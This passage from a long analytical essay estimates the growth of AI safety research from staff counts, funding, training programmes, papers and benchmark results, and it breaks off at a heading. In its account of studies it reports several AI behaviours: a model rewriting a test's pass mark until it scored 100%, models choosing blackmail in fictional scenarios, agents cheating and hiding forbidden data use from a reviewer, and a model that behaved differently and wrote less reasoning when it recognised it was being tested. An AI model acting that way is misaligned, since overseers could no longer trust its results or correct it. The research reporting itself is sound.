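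Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, independently estimated that about 30 people worked on technical safety in 2017 and 100 in 2022. His totals are much lower than McAleese's because he counted only about ten groups of roughly ten people, but they imply growth of 27% a year, close to the 26% between McAleese's two counts. A rate slightly above 25% therefore seems a better guess for the years up to 2025 than the fitted 21%.

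### Who counts as a safety researcher

The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety and leaves out much of the work done elsewhere. A machine-learning academic who spends a third of her time on alignment is hard to find from a list of organisations, as is an engineer at an AI company who tests a model's safety for two months before each release. McAleese acknowledges that such part-time contributors could add considerably to the real total.

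Even for the listed organisations, his counts were sometimes far off. The table lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there put the figure at about 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people did work relevant to transformative AI, while the rest worked across AI ethics and the humanities. The errors go in both directions, and there is no strong reason to think they cancel out.

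Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety differ most in their counts of safety teams inside AI companies. McAleese estimates, partly from what the teams publish, that they have 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for their own numbers for a column that ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* They declined, so she had the business intelligence firm Glass.ai search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic.

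Using Glass.ai's figure for these companies instead of McAleese's would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. But Glass.ai counted a wider range of work, including security and protecting users' mental health, and included people on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said it "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of every key team. If that is right, the company's true number depends on how much of an ordinary engineer's week counts as safety work, which outsiders can't determine.

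Broader definitions give still larger numbers. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* claimed that 2,000 to 3,500 people worked full-time on AI safety research in 2025, but an automated check on the same site found the claim only partly supported. Its source, apparently an article by 80,000 Hours, says that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, and not all of them on power-seeking AI. Some would be working on misuse, for example. For catastrophe risk as defined here, McAleese's narrower count is closer to what the formula needs, though a good deal of security work also makes it harder for a dangerous system to escape.

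The choice of definition affects the field's estimated size more than its estimated growth rate. If broad and narrow counts grow at the same rate, the logarithmic formula gives an extra year about the same value with either. But taking the stock from a narrow count and the new labour from a broad one would overstate that value. For example, combining the stock of 2,900 with a year's work by 3,000 people would imply that the field doubles its total work in that year.

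A headcount also treats everyone as equally productive. One reader of the 2022 count brought up Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's contributions come from the square root of its members. By that rule, 20 people would do half the work in a field of 400, and 33 would in a field of 1,100. This productive core would have grown 18% a year while the whole field grew 40%. In McAleese's model of how posts are distributed on the Alignment Forum, by contrast, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of posts, because it adds prolific and occasional writers in the same proportions as before. He doubted that more posts would always mean more progress, because that depends on whether people can divide up the large problems.

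### How safety compares with capabilities

Estimates of the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers vary by a factor of ten, mostly because counts of capabilities researchers differ. In an argument about buying time, Linch used 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, a ratio of one to a hundred. Todd estimated that more than 100,000 people worked on capabilities in 2022, for a ratio of one to a thousand. McAleese's capabilities figure was far lower because he counted only people who advance the state of the art. At the companies Glass.ai examined, 373 of more than 11,000 employees worked on safety, or about one in thirty. Many of those employees presumably work in sales, law or administration, so the ratio among researchers alone must be higher.

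The trend may matter more. A reader of the 2025 count compared it with the growth of AI companies and machine-learning papers, and guessed that capabilities research was growing 30% to 40% a year. If capabilities research grows 35% a year, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about 10% a year when safety grows 21%, and by about 7% when safety grows 26%. The ratio rises only at the highest rates in the table.

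The ratio isn't part of the logarithmic formula, but it matters if more capable systems need more safety work, and it matters to anyone choosing between joining a safety team and buying time. Using McAleese's estimate of 600 instead of Linch's 300 would halve the hundredfold gap between the two careers, but the number of capabilities staff has also grown since Linch's estimate, so the gap has probably not changed much.

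### Money

Funding has grown much faster than staff. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

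*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest for people who seek or give grants, puts these figures beside those of other funders. Many are best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
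| Four smaller funders | $16M | $50M |
| Sum | $541M | $1,780M |

The bulletin gives $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, more than the funder's own figure of $351 million, because the bulletin adds up public grants from two funds with a wider scope. Longview's figure for 2026 is double the rise in the total on its website between December and June. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people in the programme behind its $250 million, so some of that money is not for AI safety in the sense used here. Without the foundation, the 2026 total would still be about $1.5 billion, nearly three times the 2025 total.

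Some grants may also be counted twice, when one funder gives money to another that passes it on. Adding recipients' announcements to the funders' totals can cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, three funders already in the table. An estimate should add up either what funders give or what organisations receive, not both.

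Funders also commit money before grantees spend it. Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026 include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Redwood and Epoch will spend much of their grants in 2027 and later. Redwood had 10 technical staff on McAleese's list, so its new grant comes to about $3.5 million a year per person. Redwood must be planning to hire many more people or buy much more computing power, and probably both, since Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries.

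Company spending on safety is mostly hidden. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. The team had about 20 people, and OpenAI dissolved it within a year, according to Mint. The promised computing power would have been worth far more than any grant of the time, and the episode is a reason not to count announced resources as work done. McAleese's lists give government staff numbers but not budgets. The AI Security Institute has 75 people across the two lists, the European AI Office has 50, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart, has 10.

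Even the $1.8 billion in philanthropic funding expected for 2026 is only 0.4% to 0.9% of total AI investment, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion in his argument with Christiano. The comparison leaves out what companies themselves spend on safety, which could easily be more than the philanthropic total.

### From trainee to researcher

Whether this money turns into research depends on how quickly the field can train and hire people. The best-known route into the field is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, it places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced an expansion to three cohorts a year. With cohorts of that size, MATS would train about 360 people a year, equal to 60% of the number of technical staff on McAleese's list.

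MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If that rate held, 290 of the 360 would stay in the field, which alone would make the technical field grow 48% a year if nobody left. Less selective programmes may keep a smaller share. Information about what fellows do later also tends to come from those who did well. The 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2025 chose to take part, and successful alumni were more likely to do so. These figures also don't show how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme.

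More people already seem to finish research fellowships than join the field. About 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish one in 2026. If four in five stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join a field that McAleese estimated at 1,100 people in total. Some of the difference comes from double counting, since about a fifth of the alumni of nine leading programmes had done more than one. But many fellows probably don't find a full-time safety job soon afterwards, because organisations short of senior staff prefer to hire people who need little supervision. An estimate based on places in training programmes would therefore overstate how many researchers an extra year adds.

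Training also takes a large part of a year. *Applying to MATS* describes a 12-week research phase, after which about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The autumn 2026 cohort's first phase lasts ten weeks. A newcomer who takes the extension would therefore spend roughly eight to fifteen months in the programme. Fellows do real research during that time, but someone who begins at the start of an extra year may only become fully independent around its end, so most of the year's useful work would come from people already in the field.

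This lag has little effect on an estimate that assumes steady growth. In a field that grows 26% a year, at least a fifth of the staff have been there for less than a year, so effective labour is always somewhat below the headcount, but it grows at the same rate. The lag matters when hiring speeds up suddenly. If the field doubled in a year, half of its staff would be new, and experienced people would have to spend time teaching them, so research might rise by much less than half in that year and catch up in the next.

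Mentors are the scarcer resource. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, MATS can't grow much unless more senior researchers give up some of their own research time, and running three cohorts a year instead of two takes more of that time. Growth can compound because today's fellows can become mentors, but this takes several years. Computing power is easier to buy. Each autumn fellow gets $8,000 of it a month and a monthly stipend of $5,000. For a cohort of 120, both together cost about $3.6 million over ten weeks, which is little for funders that expect to give well over a billion dollars in the year.

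Funders are short of people too. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. By the bulletin's figures, it has 70 people working on AI safety, or about $14 million in grants per person in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now usually needs one approval besides the grantmaker's own. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

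Faster grants don't remove the delays inside the organisations that receive them. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. A threefold rise in funding therefore shouldn't go into the formula for the value of an extra year as a threefold rise in labour. If TAI arrived in 2027, much of the money committed in 2026 would have bought little research by then. If it arrived in 2028, the organisations would have had another year to hire people, train them and put them to work.

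## Measuring what alignment research produces

Staff and grants measure the inputs to safety research, but the value of an extra year depends on its output. So far the estimate has only assumed how output depends on inputs, and measuring output directly would test that assumption. With a workforce growing 26% a year, yearly progress would stay level under logarithmic returns and rise about 12% a year under square-root returns. Four kinds of measure might settle this: publication counts, safety test scores, the behaviour of successive models, and expert judgement.

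### Papers and citations

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. An AI model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
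| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of papers grew about 150% a year, while McAleese's count of technical staff grew 26%. That works out to one paper for every six researchers in 2022 and more than one paper each in 2025. Most of the new papers come from people the headcount leaves out, so this rise does not mean that safety researchers became eight times as productive. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Even the number of papers with such a link grew more than 60% a year. Some of the rise is probably also due to authors now calling their work "safety" when they would once have called it "robustness".

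The stock of papers grew from 585 at the end of 2024 to 1,329 at the end of 2025. Putting papers into the logarithmic formula in place of researcher-years, with the same three-orders-of-magnitude range, makes 2025 worth 11.9 points, about four times the 2.8 points from the headcount. This calculation treats every paper as an equal step towards a solution. Nearly half of the papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or alignment training, and only nine are about control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. The count also misses workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

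The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition of AI safety and counts English-language articles by country. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, about a hundred times the conference count for the same years. American output grew 66% over the period, or about 11% a year if that figure compares the first year with the last. On the same assumption, China's output grew 36% a year and India's 74%.

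Citations might separate important papers from the rest, but they also depend on a paper's age and the size of its field. American articles have 48 citations each on average, Chinese ones 36 and Indian ones 13. India's output grew almost sixteenfold, so most of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. Papers in a growing field also collect more citations, because there are more authors to cite them. A better count would include only papers that pass a high bar, compared at the same age, which is close to what Rescher meant by first-rate discoveries. However, it would take several years to judge a paper from 2026 this way.

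### Scores on safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks test models directly, so they are more useful than papers for making an estimate. But a model can score better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and extracted the first principal component, the single combination of scores on which the models differ most. They used this component, which explained about 71% of the variation between the models, as the capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between capability and each safety benchmark.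 A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% means that the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
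| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Resists jailbreaks that another AI writes | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the top four rows measure capability about as well as a capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They called presenting a capability gain as a safety gain "safetywashing."

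A delay holds capability back, so it also holds back any safety gains that come automatically with more capable models. The extra year adds only what researchers achieve at a given level of capability. A higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of such progress, because scores tended to rise with capability anyway. A higher score on the sycophancy test would be much better evidence, since more capable models tended to do worse on it.

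Later evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested honesty in a way that separates lying from being wrong, and reported that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A later check, *Smarter models lie less*, compared MASK scores with three capability benchmarks and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52. With only 24 to 28 models in each comparison, the lowest correlation is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two suggest that honesty improves somewhat with capability.

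Benchmarks that don't track capability don't necessarily measure a single property called safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found that such benchmarks barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. In the largest study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and bias often ranked models in unrelated orders, even when they were supposed to test the same thing. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. The results were similar for models released before and after October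 2024.

Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a word like "bias" covers several behaviours, but other cases look like mislabelling. In one question on BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct reply is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Refusal scores can also mislead. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a year's gain in refusals could be only extra caution.

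A model can do well on a benchmark's headline metric without making any judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether the record of an AI agent's actions is safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. They also found a strong trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks among seven models (correlation −0.64), but it vanished when they tested 18 (+0.02). A quarter of random groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A yearly trend drawn through half a dozen model releases relies on a sample of about that size.

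### Whether new models misbehave less

AI companies describe the safety tests on each major model in a document called a system card. Trends are hard to draw from these cards because companies often change their tests between models, and the choice of test can be poor. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Outside researchers who run the same test on old and new models provide a cleaner comparison.

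Some results are encouraging. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how often a model continues misbehaving when placed in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, did not continue about 58% of the time, compared with about 92% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, from October 2025, and about 94% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Release date predicted the results better than size did. But most models pointed out the earlier misbehaviour less than 10% of the time, and the best, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so about 48% of the time.

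These numbers can go straight into the fixed-share formula. Between the two Haiku models, failures fell from 42% to 8% in nineteen months, or about 65% a year. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released a few weeks before Claude 4.5 Haiku, still failed about 24% of the time, and the fall from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet is only 30% a year. The choice of end point therefore changes the rate by a factor of two, though both rates are far above the 10% in the example from Bostrom's formula. These rates don't show that catastrophe risk is falling nearly as fast, because they describe one behaviour in one test, and the behaviours that are easiest to test may also be the easiest to fix.

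Other tests show no steady improvement. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated method to search for prompts that would make Google's Gemma models produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is uncertain because each model had only three runs and the results for Gemma 2 varied widely, but the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is large. Someone estimating progress from this test would have concluded that safety was getting worse when Gemma 3 came out and improving quickly when Gemma 4 did.

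*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases in four families of models that accept images as well as text. Attacks became more successful against the newer GPT models (by 8%) and Claude models (by 10%), and less successful against Pixtral (by 7%) and Qwen (by 5%). The whole rise for GPT came from prompts with images, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful. Claude remained the least harmful family and Pixtral the most, so the ranking of companies changed less between releases than the attack success rates within each family.

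Greater capability can make a model safer or less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares small and large versions of the same model. In 12.5% of cases, the smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely and the larger one did not. In one such case, a script measured what share of items passed a test. The small model ran it, got 71% and stopped. The large one read the script, saw that it could change the pass mark, and reran it with different marks until the result was 100%. In the Qwen3.6 family, however, the larger model was much safer than the smaller. When OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's for scheming in 2025, letting a model reason before answering didn't always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without.

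Differences between companies may matter more than differences between years. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the first 21 models tested, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample was extended to 40 models, though that change could be due to chance. Models with similar capability scores behaved differently depending on which company had built them. If that holds generally, a trend in average model behaviour partly reflects which companies released models each year.

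Measures of misbehaviour can also miss severe cases. In its review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, which it credited to changes in training. But its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so its misbehaviour figures could rise next year even if its models do not get worse.

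Models that recognise tests create the opposite error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a tenth of the tests, researchers measure a rate of 9%. If it recognises half of them, as Astra reportedly did, they measure 5%. The measured rate has fallen by 44% even though the model's behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how often a model recognises a test, and reading its written reasoning is one of the main ways to find out. But Astra wrote less when watched, so the correction is getting harder as the need for it grows.

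### An experiment that holds the model fixed

Successive models differ in size, data and training, which makes it hard to say how much safety research contributed. An alternative is to freeze a model and measure how much safer researchers can make it in a given time. AI agents have made this practical. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed in August.

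They chose ten failures that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, they had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work for up to 48 hours on a small open model, usually with two to seven billion parameters. The agents started from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent then proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the score where the others could build on it.

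On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluation measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and one further benchmark per failure stayed hidden from them entirely.

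The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark, and selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly worked in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

For the human baseline, 28 safety researchers, averaging 2.5 years of experience, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

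The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The success on hidden benchmarks shows that noise isn't the whole explanation. A fair contest would give people the same tools and number of tries, but it would cost much more. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run of five agents costs around $960 in AI use, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

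A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in some it tried to hide its forbidden use of benchmark-like data from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined cheater might be harder to catch.

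In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data, but the agent was directly optimising its score on the same test used to measure the result.

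*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a second version, narrows the title to the claim the evidence supports. The method needs a benchmark for each failure, so it can't find one nobody has thought of. The study didn't test whether the fixes survive long further training. Some failures may show up only when an agent works for days, and a 30-minute training run with quick tests wouldn't catch those. If agents can now fix measurable failures for about a thousand dollars each, an extra year of human research would be worth more on problems that have no benchmark yet, where this kind of measurement doesn't work. Whether cheap AI labour also makes the last years before TAI more valuable is a separate question.

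The study is also the best evidence so far on duplication, the λ in the research formula. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used essentially the same approach, and on power seeking 95% did. That fits the worry that many copies of one model have the same ideas. But the variety of ideas was unrelated to how well a run did. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Each condition had a single run, so this only suggests that sharing results offsets some of the loss from duplication.

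### Expert judgement and company grades

Some safety work, such as deciding whether a theory of how models form goals is right, has no score, so someone has to judge it. The conference count was meant to include a rating of each paper's relevance to existential risk, but this was dropped because AI models rated papers badly and people's judgements could contradict one another.

Judgement may fail most seriously on AI-produced research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets aside sabotage and cases where researchers know they have failed to find a solution. It argues that automated research could still go wrong because its results look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Experts would then mistakenly report fast progress. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using preset tests instead of judgement, which is possible only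 where such tests exist.

Company indexes use more structured judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade AI companies on their practices. A company can raise its grade by publishing a safety policy or allowing outside testing. These steps may well reduce risk, and they bear on whether companies take on the alignment tax. But the grades are poor evidence of research progress, because a company can adopt good practices using methods that are years old, and a letter grade doesn't convert into a share of the problem solved.

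Researchers can also ask experts directly how much an extra year would change the risk, and this is the only measure that comes in the right units. The estimate of one percentage point of risk per year in the 2022 paper on timelines was such a judgement. Putting that kind of number into a formula for the value of a year mostly restates the expert's opinion. Christiano's over-optimistic schedule for RLHF shows that even people doing the work can misjudge its pace. Experts would be more useful if they forecast results that someone can check within a year, such as which present methods will still work on the next generation of models. Their record on those forecasts would show how much weight to give their estimates of risk.

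### Which measures can supply a growth rate

Publication counts are not a reliable measure of the growth rate, because estimates based on them range from 11% to 150% a year, depending on what counts as safety research and who does the counting. Raw benchmark scores are not reliable either, since a large part of any rise may be due to capability. Benchmarks could still help if someone compared models of equal capability from different years, using tests, such as those for sycophancy, on which scores don't improve with capability alone. With enough models, the difference in scores would be the part of the gain that is not due to capability.

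Tests of misbehaviour can show how much one specific behaviour changes each year, if the test stays the same and the models don't recognise it. For safety as a whole, the results are currently contradictory, with failures falling 65% a year in one test and attacks succeeding more often against newer models in another. Company grades are useful for measuring something separate, how quickly companies adopt what researchers already know.

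The fixed-model experiment is the most promising basis for estimating f in the fixed-share formula, if researchers repeat it every year. If the best methods closed 40% of the gap on a frozen model one year and 55% the next, the remaining gap would have shrunk from 60% to 45% of the original, so f would be a quarter. The agents doing the work would also have to be frozen, because otherwise the experiment would mostly measure how much AI agents had improved.

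The August study already contains a rough version of this. Without their survey of earlier research, the agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. The difference is an estimate, from a single run, of how much the existing literature contributes to one problem. Running the same agent with this year's literature and then with last year's would show how much the year's research added. The result would cover only failures that have tests, so it would probably overstate progress on alignment as a whole.

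Nobody has published such a series. For now, workforce growth is the most usable rate, and it is unclear whether returns keep yearly progress constant or raise it by about 12% a year.

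## Testing whether safety effort follows the calendar or AI capability

The safety field's growth of 26% a year may come from the passage of time, or people may join the field, fund it and write laws because AI systems have become capable and alarming. Both explanations fit the past, because AI also improved every year. They predict different growth during a delay, which adds a year to the calendar but may add no capability.

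Christiano argued for the second explanation in 2023. He thought policy responses depended largely on what AI systems could do, and expected technical work on risk to "increase radically" as the systems became risky. This is the salience hypothesis, where salience means how visible and immediate AI's capabilities and dangers are to researchers, companies, funders and governments.

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano predicted that alignment would take 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and doubted that funders could tell useful alignment work from useless work, or from money spent to save face after a small accident. Philanthropic funding for 2026 is under 1% of AI investment, which is below both ranges, but the companies' own spending on safety could lift the share into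 either one.

### Separating two things that rise together

Suppose safety labour grows each year at the rate

g = β + γk,

where k is the yearly gain in AI capability, measured in points on some index, β is the growth that would happen anyway, and γ is the extra growth that each point of capability brings. As long as k stays the same, the data reveal only the total, g. If k changes and β doesn't, the change in g divided by the change in k gives γ.

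Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. If all of the safety field's growth came from rising AI capability, the field's growth rate should have nearly doubled in 2024, and if none did, the rate should have stayed the same.

Headcounts can't yet be used to tell whether safety effort follows the calendar or AI capability. The April 2024 break falls roughly midway between McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts, so his 26% average fits steady growth as well as it fits 17% growth before the break and 35% after it. A third count in late 2027 would be about 960 technical staff if growth is steady and 1,110 if it rose after the break. That gap of about 15% is smaller than the error in his 2022 forecast, so the test has to use other measures and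 more sudden events.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI far more visible but not much more capable, since similar models already existed. AI capability has grown faster since April 2024, without any single event that everyone noticed. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked real companies, were visible and alarming.

### After ChatGPT

The founding dates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give a rough before-and-after comparison:

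| Year founded | Technical groups | Non-technical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

ChatGPT came out so late in 2022 that nearly all of that year's new groups must have started before it. People founded 23 technical groups in 2021 and 2022 and 25 in the next two years, which shows no sign of a response to ChatGPT. The number of new non-technical groups rose from 6 to 18. Steady growth of 30% a year, the rate McAleese fitted, would have produced about 10, but with numbers this small, steady growth would still give a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The list also probably misses some older groups that closed before 2025, which would exaggerate the increase.

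Government bodies are clearer evidence that safety effort follows AI capability. None of those on McAleese's lists began before 2023. The British and American institutes started that year and the European AI Office in 2024, and together the three have about 135 of the field's 1,100 people. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain all of this, because the European Union had proposed the law behind its office in 2021. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, or about 88% a year, though some may only have relabelled their existing work.

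Christiano had predicted roughly this difference. He expected information about AI capabilities to matter more for policy than for investment or researchers' interest, unless a major accident came first.

Conference papers suggest that technical researchers responded too, but that these researchers came from outside the established groups. The number of safety papers at the three main conferences doubled in 2023 and then rose 3.7-fold in 2024. Authors submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, so many of them would have started the work within about a year of ChatGPT's release, a plausible delay for people who had to change topics first. They may not have been motivated by alarm, though. ChatGPT also gave academics a popular new kind of system to study, and they could work on topics such as jailbreaks without being worried about extinction.

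Funding data from this period don't help with this test because the crypto exchange FTX, whose charitable Future Fund had become one of the field's large donors, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out.

### After progress sped up in 2024

If researchers respond to capability itself, the number of safety papers should have grown faster after April 2024, allowing for a delay of about a year. Instead, growth slowed. The number rose 3.7-fold in 2024 and doubled in 2025, while safety's share of accepted papers rose 2.8-fold and then 1.45-fold. The fading effect of ChatGPT may have hidden a smaller effect of faster AI progress, but the series shows no sign of one.

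Legislation also progressed unevenly. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and a year later he signed a narrower one.

Funding fits the hypothesis better. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025, and it expects them to nearly triple in 2026. But better AI also makes the owners of AI companies richer, so funding can follow capability without anyone becoming more worried. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and some of that will probably pay for safety work. If capability had stalled in 2024, they would presumably have much less to donate.

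### The break-in at Hugging Face

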